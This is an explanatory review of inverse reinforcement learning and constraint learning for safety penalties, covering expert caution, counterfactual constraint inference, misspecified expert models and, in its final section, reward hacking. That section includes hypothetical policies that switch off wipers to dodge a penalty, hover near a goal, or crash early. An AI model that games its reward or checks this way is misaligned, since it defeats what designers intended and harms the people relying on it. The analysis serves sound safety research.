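Demonstrations often show that experts avoid something without showing how bad it would be. A driver goes around both a puddle and an open manhole, but takes much more care near the manhole. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses this difference in care to estimate how serious a hazard is.

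In their game, a player walks along the edge of a cliff and sometimes slips in a random direction. Before each move, the player chooses a level of care, c. The probability of moving as intended is 1 − 2^(−c), so each extra level halves the chance of a slip, but it also lowers the player's score.

A simplified version shows why this reveals the size of a loss. Suppose each level of care costs 1 point and every slip leads to a loss of L. The player's expected cost is

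c + L × 2^(−c)

For a loss of 10 points the best level of care is 3, and for a loss of 1,000 points it is 9. An observer can also infer the loss from the level a player chooses. An extra level is worth adding only if it saves more than 1 point, so a player who chooses level 9 must believe the loss is between 512 and 1,024 points. If players could not choose a level of care, they might take the same detour for both losses.

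Hanslope and Aitchison tested the idea on a four-by-six grid. As a baseline, they applied a standard maximum-entropy method, with no measure of care, to 10,000 computer-generated runs. It found the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling off. With care included, ten runs by one of the researchers were enough to show that the fall was severe, although the estimates varied a lot from square to square. Care was not the only difference between the two tests, though, because moves in the baseline had no random slips.

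Real operators do not press a key to indicate how careful they are being. The researchers suggest inferring care from how fast people act, but drivers also slow down when they are tired or lost, or when they see a police car. Caution also depends on what the operator believes is dangerous. It can reveal the size of a loss that never happened, which is valuable, but it can't reveal a hazard the operator doesn't know about.

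If the signal can be measured, collecting it takes almost no effort. This is also a reason to record more than the controls, such as where drivers look and how early they lift off the throttle.

### Putting hazards into a simulator

Designers can produce as many accidents as they want in a simulator. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), a generator trained on human crash data steers simulated traffic towards a chosen kind of collision. In two sets of runs, it produced sideswipes 14.7% and 11.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% and 0.7% for the baseline. The scenes were meant for testing vehicles, but they could also supply examples for learning a penalty.

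Another option is to ask experts to drive closer to a suspected hazard. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* starts from a state that the current data mark as unsafe and looks for the direction in which the unsafe region seems to extend furthest. It then chooses a new start and goal that are near that region but probably safe, so that the expert's best route runs along the region's edge and shows where it is.

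Simulated hazards have the wrong frequency, which matters whenever the policy cannot detect the hazard in time. Suppose slowing down for the bridge reduces reward by 0.1 and sliding on ice reduces it by 200. If one crossing in ten is icy in the simulator, slowing prevents an average loss of 20 per crossing, far more than the 0.1 it gives up. If the real figure is one crossing in 10,000, slowing prevents an average loss of only 0.02, so the policy would do better not to slow down.

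Designers can correct for this by giving each icy crossing a weight of 0.001 in training, but only if they know the real frequency. Five hundred crossings without ice would only put an upper bound of 0.6% on it. At that rate, slowing would prevent an average loss of 1.2 per crossing, so those crossings alone cannot show whether the van should slow down. Designers need to get the frequency from another source, such as weather data.

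Simulation also takes engineering work, and it cannot include a hazard nobody thought of. The crash data used to train a generator includes some hazards its designers might not have imagined, but only kinds of crash that have already happened.

### Counterfactuals from safe demonstrations

A learner can sometimes infer a hazard without any unsafe data, real or simulated. As in other inverse constraint learning, the task reward is known, so if a small change to an optimal expert's actions would have earned more reward, some constraint must forbid that change. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies this reasoning to robot control by simulating random inputs and labeling as violations those that would have earned more reward than the expert's.

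*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* extends the idea to systems whose dynamics are unknown. The method, called CF-KKT, works as follows:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the experts' recorded runs.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and change the actions at random, many times over.
3. Use the model to predict the reward of each changed version, including the estimated value of the state where it ends. Do the same for the expert's actions.
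4. Keep the versions that score higher than the expert's.
5. Train a network to mark the states in those versions as forbidden and the experts' own states as allowed.

Step 4 follows by contradiction. If a changed version scored higher without breaking any constraint, the expert could have earned more by following it and then continuing in the best permitted way. This is impossible because the expert's run was already the best permitted one.

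In the earlier example of the three routes, something on the route across the square must be forbidden, because that route scores higher than the ring road the drivers took. The canal road is slower and scores lower than the ring road, so the algorithm discards that route and learns nothing about it. This avoids the doubtful ban on the canal road that Scobee and Sastry's method would have added.

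A network trained on counterfactuals without the experts' data rejected every transition in a separate test set, including the safe ones. The "KKT" part of the method, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for a constrained optimum, helps place the boundary. Suppose driving faster would always increase the reward, yet drivers hold exactly 50 km/h on an empty road. At an optimum, something must cancel the benefit of going faster, so a limit probably lies at 50. If drivers have nothing to gain by changing their speed, no limit is needed to explain it. Constraints learned from these conditions without counterfactuals usually forbade too little.

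### How well the counterfactuals worked

The researchers first tested CF-KKT in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They scored each learned map by its overlap with the true one, which is the area marked unsafe on both maps divided by the area marked unsafe on at least one. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE (an earlier constraint learner) and 0.379 for SMODICE (an imitation method adapted to produce a map). Both comparison methods had received extra data that could include violations. For every method, the researchers marked the worst-scoring 15% of the maze as unsafe, so the overlap scores do not test how well a method estimates the total size of the unsafe area.

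They then planned routes with each map and measured the share of time spent inside a real obstacle. Even with the true map, the planner cut through the corners of some obstacles, so a share of zero was not always achievable.

| Maze | True map | CF-KKT | ICSDICE | SMODICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% | 22.6% |
| Disk | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% | 18.1% |
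| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% | 23.0% |

On five simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT had between 35% and 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, which exceeded the limit in 2.8 of every 1,000 steps with CF-KKT and 87.5 with ICSDICE. The smallest was for a robot that had to stay on one side of a line, with 54.3 violations compared with 83.0. The constraint learner trained only on safe runs, but the policies then trained on a larger dataset that included unsafe runs and was filtered using the learned constraint. These results therefore do not show that the whole process can work without unsafe data.

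The researchers also checked whether the versions kept in step 4 were unsafe, and found that at least 92% of them contained a violation on every robot. They don't give the same figure for the versions that the algorithm discarded, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from comparing rewards. The random changes were large, and on some robots most large changes might break a constraint anyway.

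A companion method is for cases where designers know the form of the constraint and need only one number. From a single demonstration, it estimated a boundary of −2.98 for one robot, where the true value was −3.0. For another, called BlockedAnt, it estimated −2.05 instead of −3.0. The researchers link this error to a demonstration that was further from optimal. The robot had to stay above the boundary, so the error would make it avoid a strip of safe ground almost one unit wide. ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which would have let the robot go almost one unit too far.

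### Hazards that offer no reward

CF-KKT can detect a hazard only if entering it would have improved on the expert's score. If the flooded underpass lies on a slow route, no version of the delivery that enters it will score higher than the expert's, so the algorithm has no basis for marking it as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a forbidden diagonal move for the same reason. Here too, the omission matters once the hazardous route becomes the best one left. Demonstrations of more varied deliveries would again help.

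The method also depends on a dynamics model learned entirely from safe driving. The random changes often push the controls to their limits, where the experts' runs contain little data. The algorithm may forbid a safe sharp turn if the model wrongly predicts that it will save time, and will miss the danger of an unsafe one if the model wrongly predicts that it will lose time. A model fitted to summer driving has no information about how the van slides on ice, so it cannot show that crossing the bridge at normal speed is unsafe. Someone who knows about the ice would have to add it to a simulator or write that penalty by hand.

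## When the assumed model of the expert is wrong

CF-KKT assumes that the expert's demonstration was the best one permitted. If a tired driver misses a quicker turn onto a safe street, the algorithm wrongly marks the street as forbidden. Other methods make different assumptions about how experts choose.

### Three models of how experts choose

The simplest model is that experts always take an action with the highest expected return. Ng and Russell's first algorithms assumed this.

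The *Boltzmann* model allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of choosing a is then proportional to

exp(b Q(s, a))

where b is the precision of choice. At b = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as b grows the expert approaches perfect choice. Between two safe routes whose returns differ by 1 unit, the model predicts the worse route on 27% of trips if b = 1 and on 0.7% if b = 5.

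The third model, *maximum causal entropy*, extends the maximum-entropy method to actions with uncertain outcomes. It assumes that experts maximise their return plus a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by α. Suppose a left turn leads to one road and a right turn leads to a fork with two roads, and all three roads are equally good. A Boltzmann driver turns right half the time. A causal entropy driver turns right two-thirds of the time, because the fork offers another chance to choose at random. This driver may still prefer the right turn if its roads are slightly worse.

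### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when a learner assumes one model of the expert and the expert follows another. They assume that the learner has unlimited data, so there is no sampling error, and that it finds a reward that exactly reproduces the expert's behaviour under the assumed model. They then compare this reward with the true one by two standards. The weaker requires both rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

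| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, in every state | A wrong value of b |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and others with no simple description | A wrong value of α |

The Boltzmann model is by far the most forgiving under the weaker standard, where it tolerates a driver who chooses precisely near hazards and carelessly on open roads. The stricter standard rules out this driver because it requires b to be the same in every state. Both standards rule out a driver whose habits make a second-best action the most common one, even in a single state.

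The optimal model cannot recover the full ranking even when the expert is perfect, because someone who always chooses the best option never shows which of two bad options is worse.

The stricter standard matters more for a safety penalty. The demonstrations already show roughly the best policy for the original job, but a designer also needs to know how bad the alternatives are, because one of them may look best when the job changes.

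### The price of a shortcut

Suppose a risky shortcut is worth 1 unit more than the normal route, and experts take it on 1% of trips. If c is the penalty for the shortcut, the Boltzmann model gives

exp(b(1 − c)) = 0.01 / 0.99

c = 1 + ln(99) / b

The inferred penalty is 5.6 for b = 1 but only 1.9 for b = 5. A learner that assumes precise drivers (b = 5) needs only a small penalty to explain why they rarely take the shortcut. If an urgent parcel later makes the shortcut worth 3 units, a van with the penalty of 1.9 takes it, while one with the penalty of 5.6 stays on the normal route.

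This doesn't contradict the theorem that a wrong b is harmless, because the theorem is about the whole reward. On the original job, the shortcut's total reward, 1 − c, is −4.6 with the first penalty and −0.92 with the second. The first total is five times the second, and multiplying a whole reward by a positive number never changes which policy is better, so both vans avoid the shortcut on that job.

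The trouble comes from holding the task reward fixed, as inverse constraint learning does. Let r be the shortcut's original worth, β the experts' real precision and ĉ the inferred penalty. The fit makes b(r − ĉ) equal to β(r − c), so when the worth changes to r′ the shortcut's new total is

r′ − ĉ = (r′ − r) + (β/b)(r − c)

Assuming the wrong precision b rescales the old total but not the change in the task reward. If b is too high, the old total shrinks, and a modest change in the task reward can outweigh it. The theorem does not cover this case because the new total is no longer a multiple of the true one.

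The assumed precision also affects which bans a method infers. In the three-route example, with b = 1, Scobee and Sastry's method banned the canal road because the ban reduced the divergence by 0.31, above their threshold of 0.1. With b = 5, the reduction is only 0.007, so the method does not ban the road.

Designers could not determine b from more recordings of the same job. At b = 1, halving the rate of shortcuts to 0.5% raises the estimated penalty only from 5.6 to 6.3, whereas changing b from 1 to 5 cuts it by two-thirds. Designers can estimate b from choices between safe routes, where they know how much worse each mistake is than the best choice. They can also record drivers when the shortcut is worth 2 units, since drivers with b = 1 would take it on 2.7% of trips and drivers with b = 5 on 60%. Both checks assume that b, the drivers' precision, is the same for different choices, which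 may not hold if drivers concentrate harder near danger.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

A learner must also assume how heavily experts discount the future. Suppose the harm from the shortcut comes 100 time steps (ten seconds) after the turn. With b = 1, the harm must be worth 5.6 at the moment of choice. The inferred penalty at the moment of harm is then 6.2 if the discount factor is 0.999 per step, and 15.3 if it is 0.99. Unlike a wrong b, this error changes delayed penalties relative to immediate ones, so it can change the ranking of policies even when the whole reward is learned.

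Errors in the assumed dynamics can make a penalty too strict or far too lax. At 20 m/s, the van in the earlier braking example needs 25 m to stop on a dry road and 50 m on a wet one. If experts brake 50 m from an obstacle because the road is wet, a learner that assumes a dry road may infer that they dislike being anywhere near obstacles. On a dry road, experts may still be at full speed 30 m away. A learner that assumes a wet road would predict an unavoidable collision at that point, and may infer that the experts don't mind collisions. To prevent these errors, designers can measure grip and load on each recorded trip and include both in the state.

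Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong. They expected a small error to leave the learned reward similar to the true one, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that this is not guaranteed either.

They measured the difference between two rewards with a *STARC distance*. The calculation removes potential shaping and any shift of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's average reward unchanged. It then scales both rewards to the same size and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. The distance also bounds how much return a policy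 can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

No guarantee below 0.5 is possible, however small the error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics. Suppose a reward gives 99 for entering a side road and −100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99 the two values cancel, so drivers behave as if neither existed. With a factor of 0.98, they leave a net gain of 1. Multiplying both values by 1,000 raises that gain to 1,000 without affecting drivers who discount at 0.99. A learner that assumes 0.98 therefore gets the same demonstrations whether or not the true reward includes these values, and its estimate cannot be close to both rewards.

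*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that tiny changes in behaviour can also reverse the inferred reward. If drivers split 50.1% to 49.9% between two roads, a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference. This result is less worrying than those on discounting and dynamics because, as the paper acknowledges, its proof relies on experts who are almost indifferent, which some assumptions about the true reward would rule out. The other two results do not need an unusual true reward, because every reward has a misleading counterpart that fits the same behaviour.

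That counterpart may still be absurd, like the side road with its huge rewards that cancel out. Designers can exclude many such rewards by allowing penalties only on a short list of plausible hazards, provided the list includes the real ones. Skalse and Abate describe an extreme case where only one transition carries any reward, and a wrong discount factor need not change the best policies. The theorems therefore show that a small error *can* ruin the penalty, but not how often it would in practice. A sensible precaution is to refit with several plausible discount factors and dynamics models, and to distrust any penalty that changes a lot.

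### Habit, company rules and attitudes to risk

The drivers in the earlier example slow at junctions to meet their employer's fuel rule, so the fitted penalty will be as high at an empty junction with a clear view as at a blind one. The penalty may disappear when it is fitted to data from another company. The best remedy is to add the fuel rule to the known task reward before fitting, so that the penalty is fitted only to the remaining caution. Comparing data from companies with different rules can reveal other rules missing from the task reward.

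Habits are harder to list, and the log alone may not be enough to separate them from preferences. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that if a learner infers both the reward and the behavioural model from one set of behaviour, and prefers the simplest joint explanation, degenerate solutions always exist. For example, a learner could explain a habitual detour equally well as a strong dislike of the direct road. Interviews can help, as they did at the Dow plant, and so can watching drivers on an unfamiliar route, where they have not yet formed the habit.

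All three models also assume that experts weigh each outcome by its actual probability, but people often give extra weight to losses or to small risks. Suppose a collision costs 20 units and drivers treat a 1% chance of one as if it were 5%. They will give up as much as 1 unit to avoid it, so a learner that assumes accurate weighing infers a cost of 100. The resulting policy would give up as much as 50 units to avoid a 50% chance of a collision, while drivers who judge that chance correctly would give up at most 10.

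When the model of the expert is wrong in this way, the inferred penalty depends on the level of risk in the data, and here it is 100 from rare hazards and 20 from common ones. Designers can check for this by fitting the two groups separately. If the results disagree, they can use a model that includes attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate's review covers such methods, as well as an empirical study by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which more accurate models of human behaviour reduced large errors in the inferred reward. A designer who wants to keep the drivers' extra caution about rare events should represent it as a weight on small probabilities, not as an inflated penalty for every collision.

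### Experts who differ from one another

The shortcut's 1% rate might not describe any individual driver. If one driver in fifty takes it on half of all trips and the others never do, the average is still 1%, and the fitted penalty with b = 1 is still 5.6. Fitting the reckless driver's data alone gives a penalty of 1, and fitting the others' data gives no finite estimate. Designers can detect this problem by checking whether all the shortcut trips come from a few people, but only if the log identifies the driver.

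Differences in skill cause less error than differences in values. If all drivers want the same things but some choose less precisely, the best action is still the most common one in the pooled data. The Boltzmann model therefore still finds the best policies, although it may get the size of the penalty wrong. When drivers want different things, the most common action may suit only some of them.

*Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, tested a mixture of driving styles at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The experts were three policies, one trained to account only for its own progress, one only for its effect on other cars, and one for both. Koev pooled equal amounts of their driving and fitted one reward to it with IQ-Learn, which learns the long-run value of each action and derives the reward from that. The remaining policies in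 the table were trained on the same data, with an added term that steered the reward towards a chosen style.

| Policy | Collisions | Arrivals | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish expert | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Balanced expert | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Altruistic expert | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| One reward fitted to all three | 18.0% | 23.6% | 58.4% |
| Steered towards selfish | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Steered towards balanced | 23% | 46% | 32% |
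| Steered towards altruistic | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The single reward produced a hesitant car. It collided less often than any of the experts but arrived on 23.6% of trips, compared with an average of 41% for the three experts. It had 0.76 collisions per arrival, compared with 0.46 for the balanced expert. In a simpler grid version of the junction, the car stopped before the crossing and stayed there, even when there was no traffic.

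Koev plausibly attributes the hesitation to conflicting demonstrations, but the experts were also poor. All three collided on at least a quarter of their trips, and one never reached its destination. The main results don't include a run of IQ-Learn on a single style, so they don't show how much of the hesitation came from mixing styles. Koev also treats the balanced car's lower collision rate, 23% against its expert's 25%, as evidence that it picked up skills from the other styles. But the difference is within the variation between test runs, and the car also completed fewer trips.

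Steering recovered recognisably different styles, but it required a hand-written score for progress, collisions and disruption to other cars. Koev acknowledges that this brings back some of the work that learning was meant to avoid. The planned tests with deliberately dangerous drivers in the data did not take place.

The other remedy is to assume several types of driver, each with its own reward, and alternate between assigning trips to types and refitting the rewards. Koev describes this as more computationally demanding and does not test it. This seems better for a safety penalty because designers can inspect each type and discard the reckless one, whereas steering keeps every driver's data and relies on the hand-written score to counteract the bad examples.

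### Options the expert did not have

A learner interprets each choice by comparing it with the alternatives, so it must also assume what those alternatives were. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers higher prices and fewer peanuts.

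They tested such errors in four simulated grids containing patches of lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person chose the best run from one set of options, and a robot interpreted the choice using a different set. For each kind of mismatch, they compared 24 pairs of sets and measured how much less return the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options.

| Robot's assumed options | Did the person have the best option? | Mean loss |
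|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options included | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options included | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row came from a few disastrous cases, the worst of which lost 24.7 points. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot considers. For example, a person may have only two routes, both bad, and take the one with slightly less lava. A robot that considers only shorter alternatives with even less lava will infer that the person wanted lava and a long trip.

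A realistic bias in the simulated person caused a milder error, with a loss of 0.666. The person considered only runs that reached the goal, all of which crossed lava, while the robot assumed the person was also considering runs that avoided both.

Suppose roadworks close the ring road, so the van's drivers go slowly through a flooded underpass. If the log doesn't record the closure, the learner will infer that the drivers preferred the underpass to the ring road, and the penalty for floodwater may be close to zero or negative. When a penalty rewards an obvious hazard, designers have good reason to check which other routes were open that day. They should log closures, weight limits and anything else that removes an option.

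When the real options are unknown, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many instead of too few, since the worst cases arose only when the robot's set left out some of the person's real options. But extra options still caused a mean loss of 0.228 when the best one was not really available to the person. They also predictably mislead methods that infer bans. For example, if a quick bridge is too weak for the drivers' vans and the learner's model leaves this out, the drivers' avoidance of the bridge looks like evidence of a hidden hazard. CF-KKT has a similar problem, because some of its random variations may need faster reactions than any person has.

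### Cues missing from the log

Experts often respond to something the log doesn't contain. Suppose the shortcut is an alley, and drivers take it only when they can see it is empty, which happens on 1% of trips. A learner without that information treats their choices as random, and with b = 1 it infers a penalty of 5.6 for every trip through the alley. If a parcel makes the alley worth 6 units, the van will drive through it even when people are there, while the real drivers would still wait for it to be empty.

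In this case the fitted penalty is too high when the alley is empty and too low when people are in it. The warning sign is that the expert's choices look random in the log but predictable on video. The best remedy is to record the missing cue and give the van a sensor for it. If the van cannot detect people in the alley, designers should set the penalty as if people were there.

The learned penalty can also depend on a recorded signal instead of the real cause, a problem known as *causal confusion*. Drivers slow down in rain and switch on their wipers. If the log records the wipers but not the rain, the learner may penalize driving fast with the wipers on. This penalty would fit the log well, but it would not apply on a road still wet after the rain has stopped. If the policy also controlled the wipers, it could avoid the penalty by turning them off.

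In more recordings of ordinary driving, wipers and rain would still mostly occur together. Designers need cases where one occurs without the other, such as wipers clearing dust on a dry road. They can also put drivers in a simulator and change one cue at a time. If drivers ignore the wipers but slow down when the road is wet, the penalty should depend on whether the road is wet.

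## How a policy games a learned penalty

If a van's learned penalty depends on whether the wipers are on, the policy can lower the penalty by turning them off. It can learn this without anyone programming it, because it tries many behaviours during training, which reinforces those that score higher. Training therefore tends to find cases where the penalty is too low, even if those cases were almost absent from the data used to fit and test the penalty.

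### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a learned penalty is off by 0.01 on nearly all the data, but 10 too low in one state that makes up a millionth of the data. The average error is

0.999999 × 0.01 + 0.000001 × 10 ≈ 0.01001

which is almost what it would be without the bad state. A test on 100,000 randomly chosen time steps has a 90% chance of missing that state altogether. Yet a policy that learns to reach it gains 10 in undeserved reward at every visit. If the policy spends 1% of its time there, the average error on its own driving is 0.11, eleven times the figure from the test.

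Researchers measure the resulting harm as *regret*, the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy that training produced. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, meaning the task reward minus the learned penalty. If training finds the policy with the highest learned return, then

regret per step ≤ E*|r̂ − r| + Ê|r̂ − r|

where E* averages over the states and actions of the best policy, and Ê over those of the trained policy. The learned reward can underrate the best policy by at most E*|r̂ − r| and overrate the trained policy by at most Ê|r̂ − r|. Since the trained policy does at least as well on the learned reward, it can really be worse by no more than the sum.

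Held-out expert demonstrations give a fair estimate of the error on the best policy's states, because good drivers go roughly where the best policy would, but they can't be used to estimate the error on the trained policy's states, because that policy doesn't exist before training. In the example, the error is about 0.01 on the expert's states and could be anything up to 10 on the trained policy's states. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Fluri and colleagues (2025) for the general point that low prediction error need not imply low regret.

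A low error on the data does limit the regret if the data cover every state the two policies visit. Let κ be the largest ratio between a policy's share of time in a state and that state's share of the data. The average error on the policy's driving is then at most κ times the average error on the data. If a state takes up 1% of the policy's time but only a millionth of the data, κ is at least 10,000. An average error of 0.01 on the data then gives an upper bound of at least 100 for the average error on the policy's driving, which is too loose to be useful.

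*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related bound for a reward learned in one setting and reused in another. The regret is at most a constant times the error in the transferred estimate of long-run return. The constant grows with the square root of κ for the best policy. It also grows tenfold when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, other things being equal, so the guarantee is weaker for longer tasks. It grows without limit as the policy becomes less random, so the guarantee is also weaker for more strongly optimised policies.

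One simple way to optimise a learned reward is to generate N candidates and keep the one with the highest score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound for this method that grows with the largest error anywhere (10 in the example), not the average error. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly judges a learned reward by the true return of the policy it produces, as well as by its prediction error on reference data.

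### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁ be the return under the learned reward and J₂ the return under the true one. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the learned return and worsens the true one.

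In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because a larger set never scores lower than a smaller one.

If the robot can act at random, even that reward becomes hackable. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns 1 true point and no learned points. Cleaning just the attic on half of all days averages 0.5 points on both, so the worse policy gets the higher learned reward.

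Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this almost always happens. Suppose the set contains some policy and every policy reachable from it by a sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem applies to the set of all policies, to the policies within any fixed margin of the best, and to those that are nearly deterministic, so excluding bad or erratic policies doesn't avoid the result.

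A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless the learned and true rewards rank all policies the same way, some small change in behaviour raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A penalty fitted to a limited number of demonstrations will hardly ever rank every policy correctly, so designers should assume that it is hackable.

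This is weaker evidence of danger than it may sound. The definition counts a reversal even when the two policies are almost equally good. It also counts reversals involving policies with a low learned return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

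"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that for any finite set of policies, such as ten finished driving programs, there are unhackable rewards that neither copy the true ranking nor give every policy the same score. A particular learned penalty may not be one of them.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what a designer would worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as a van trained to copy experts, and a learned reward that correlates with the true reward on that policy's runs. The learned reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. A van that learned to drive less safely than the copying van, with no compensating benefit, would count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this definition is less strict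 than Skalse and colleagues'.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls as training on the learned reward continues, so early improvement does not rule out later failure.

### Exploiting the simulator

Policies usually train in simulators and can exploit the simulator's errors too. If the simulated tyres grip slightly too well on one bend, the policy may learn to drive the van too fast there.

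*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) connects this problem to reward hacking. It calls a simulator exploitable if some policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality, under the same reward. It proves that, on the same broad sets of policies, every simulator is exploitable unless the policies rank exactly the same in it as in reality or all get the same return in it.

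The earlier proof doesn't work here because return is not a linear function of the dynamics. The new proof compares how the two returns change as the policy changes. If a small change raises the simulated return and lowers the real one, the two returns rank the policies before and after it in opposite orders. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings are the same. The argument holds for any two returns of this kind, so it also proves Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case and should cover a policy trained with a wrong penalty in a wrong simulator.

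The paper also shows how far ahead a policy can safely plan. Let δ be the simulator's largest error, meaning the most probability it ever assigns to the wrong next states. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and a designer will tolerate reversals of size ε. Larger reversals, in which each return favours a different policy by more than ε, are impossible if

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

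The left side is the effective planning horizon in steps. With a simulator error of 1% and a tolerance of 1, the limit is 11 steps, so at ten steps per second the van could plan just over a second ahead. To plan ten seconds ahead with the same tolerance, it would need a simulator error of about 0.01%.

A particular simulator may still be harmless beyond the limit, because the formula covers the worst possible one. But the size of the reversals the formula allows grows roughly with the square of the horizon. This matters for safety penalties because a dangerous choice may come many steps before the accident.

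### Making the episode longer or shorter

A reward can favour long or short runs regardless of what the policy does in them. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this in adversarial imitation, where a classifier D estimates the probability that an action came from an expert. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the policy gains by prolonging a run. Another, log D, is never positive, so the policy gains by ending the run early.

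In their smallest example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A policy goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The best classifier gives these rewards, in natural logarithms:

| Move | Expert's share | Policy's share | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

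With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy earns 1.78 on the direct route and 2.44 on the detour. The classifier correctly gives no reward for the step backwards, but that step lets the policy move forwards again and collect the same reward a second time.

The effect appeared in a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, a policy trained on the positive reward completely failed to imitate the experts. The same bias helps in tasks where a robot should stay upright. With an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for everything, a simulated hopping robot still learned to earn about a third of the expert's score. That policy used no demonstrations, yet it did better than one trained to copy them. A good result from adversarial training may therefore depend little on the demonstrations.

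Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by learning a reward for the state after a run ends. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this means adding extra end states to the environment.

The excavator reward has the same weakness on paper, since each of its three terms pays up to 1 per step until the bucket reaches the goal or 280 steps have passed. Suppose the bucket is about to arrive at step 100. If it arrives, the reward stops. If it hovers beside the goal until step 280, it can earn up to

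3 × 180 = 540

more, undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain would still be worth up to about 250 at step 100, and the formula includes no bonus for arriving.

If the closeness and infraction terms stay near 1, hovering is worthwhile as long as the handling term stays above −2, which requires a KL divergence of less than 3 from the experts' handling.

Agarwal and colleagues do not report hovering, and they say that their final policy completes the task, so the hovering is an inference from the formula. Training lasted only 500 episodes, which may explain why they did not see it. A bucket moving randomly close to the goal would often touch it by accident, so the policy would seldom experience how much reward hovering can bring.

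A penalty that is never zero can create the opposite incentive, to end the episode early. Suppose designers subtract −log D from the van's task reward, and a collision ends the episode. Once training has succeeded, driving exactly like the experts still incurs a penalty of 0.69 per step. A crash that the classifier is 99% sure no expert made incurs a single penalty of 4.6, which is less than the total for seven more steps of expert driving. Unless the rest of the trip earns enough task reward, the best policy is to crash early. This example is also an inference, but Kostrikov and colleagues report that policies commonly end episodes early when the reward starts out mostly negative.

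### Irrelevant features

A classifier can also separate experts from the policy using details irrelevant to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. When they added an irrelevant blue block and green block, the classifier achieved perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations.

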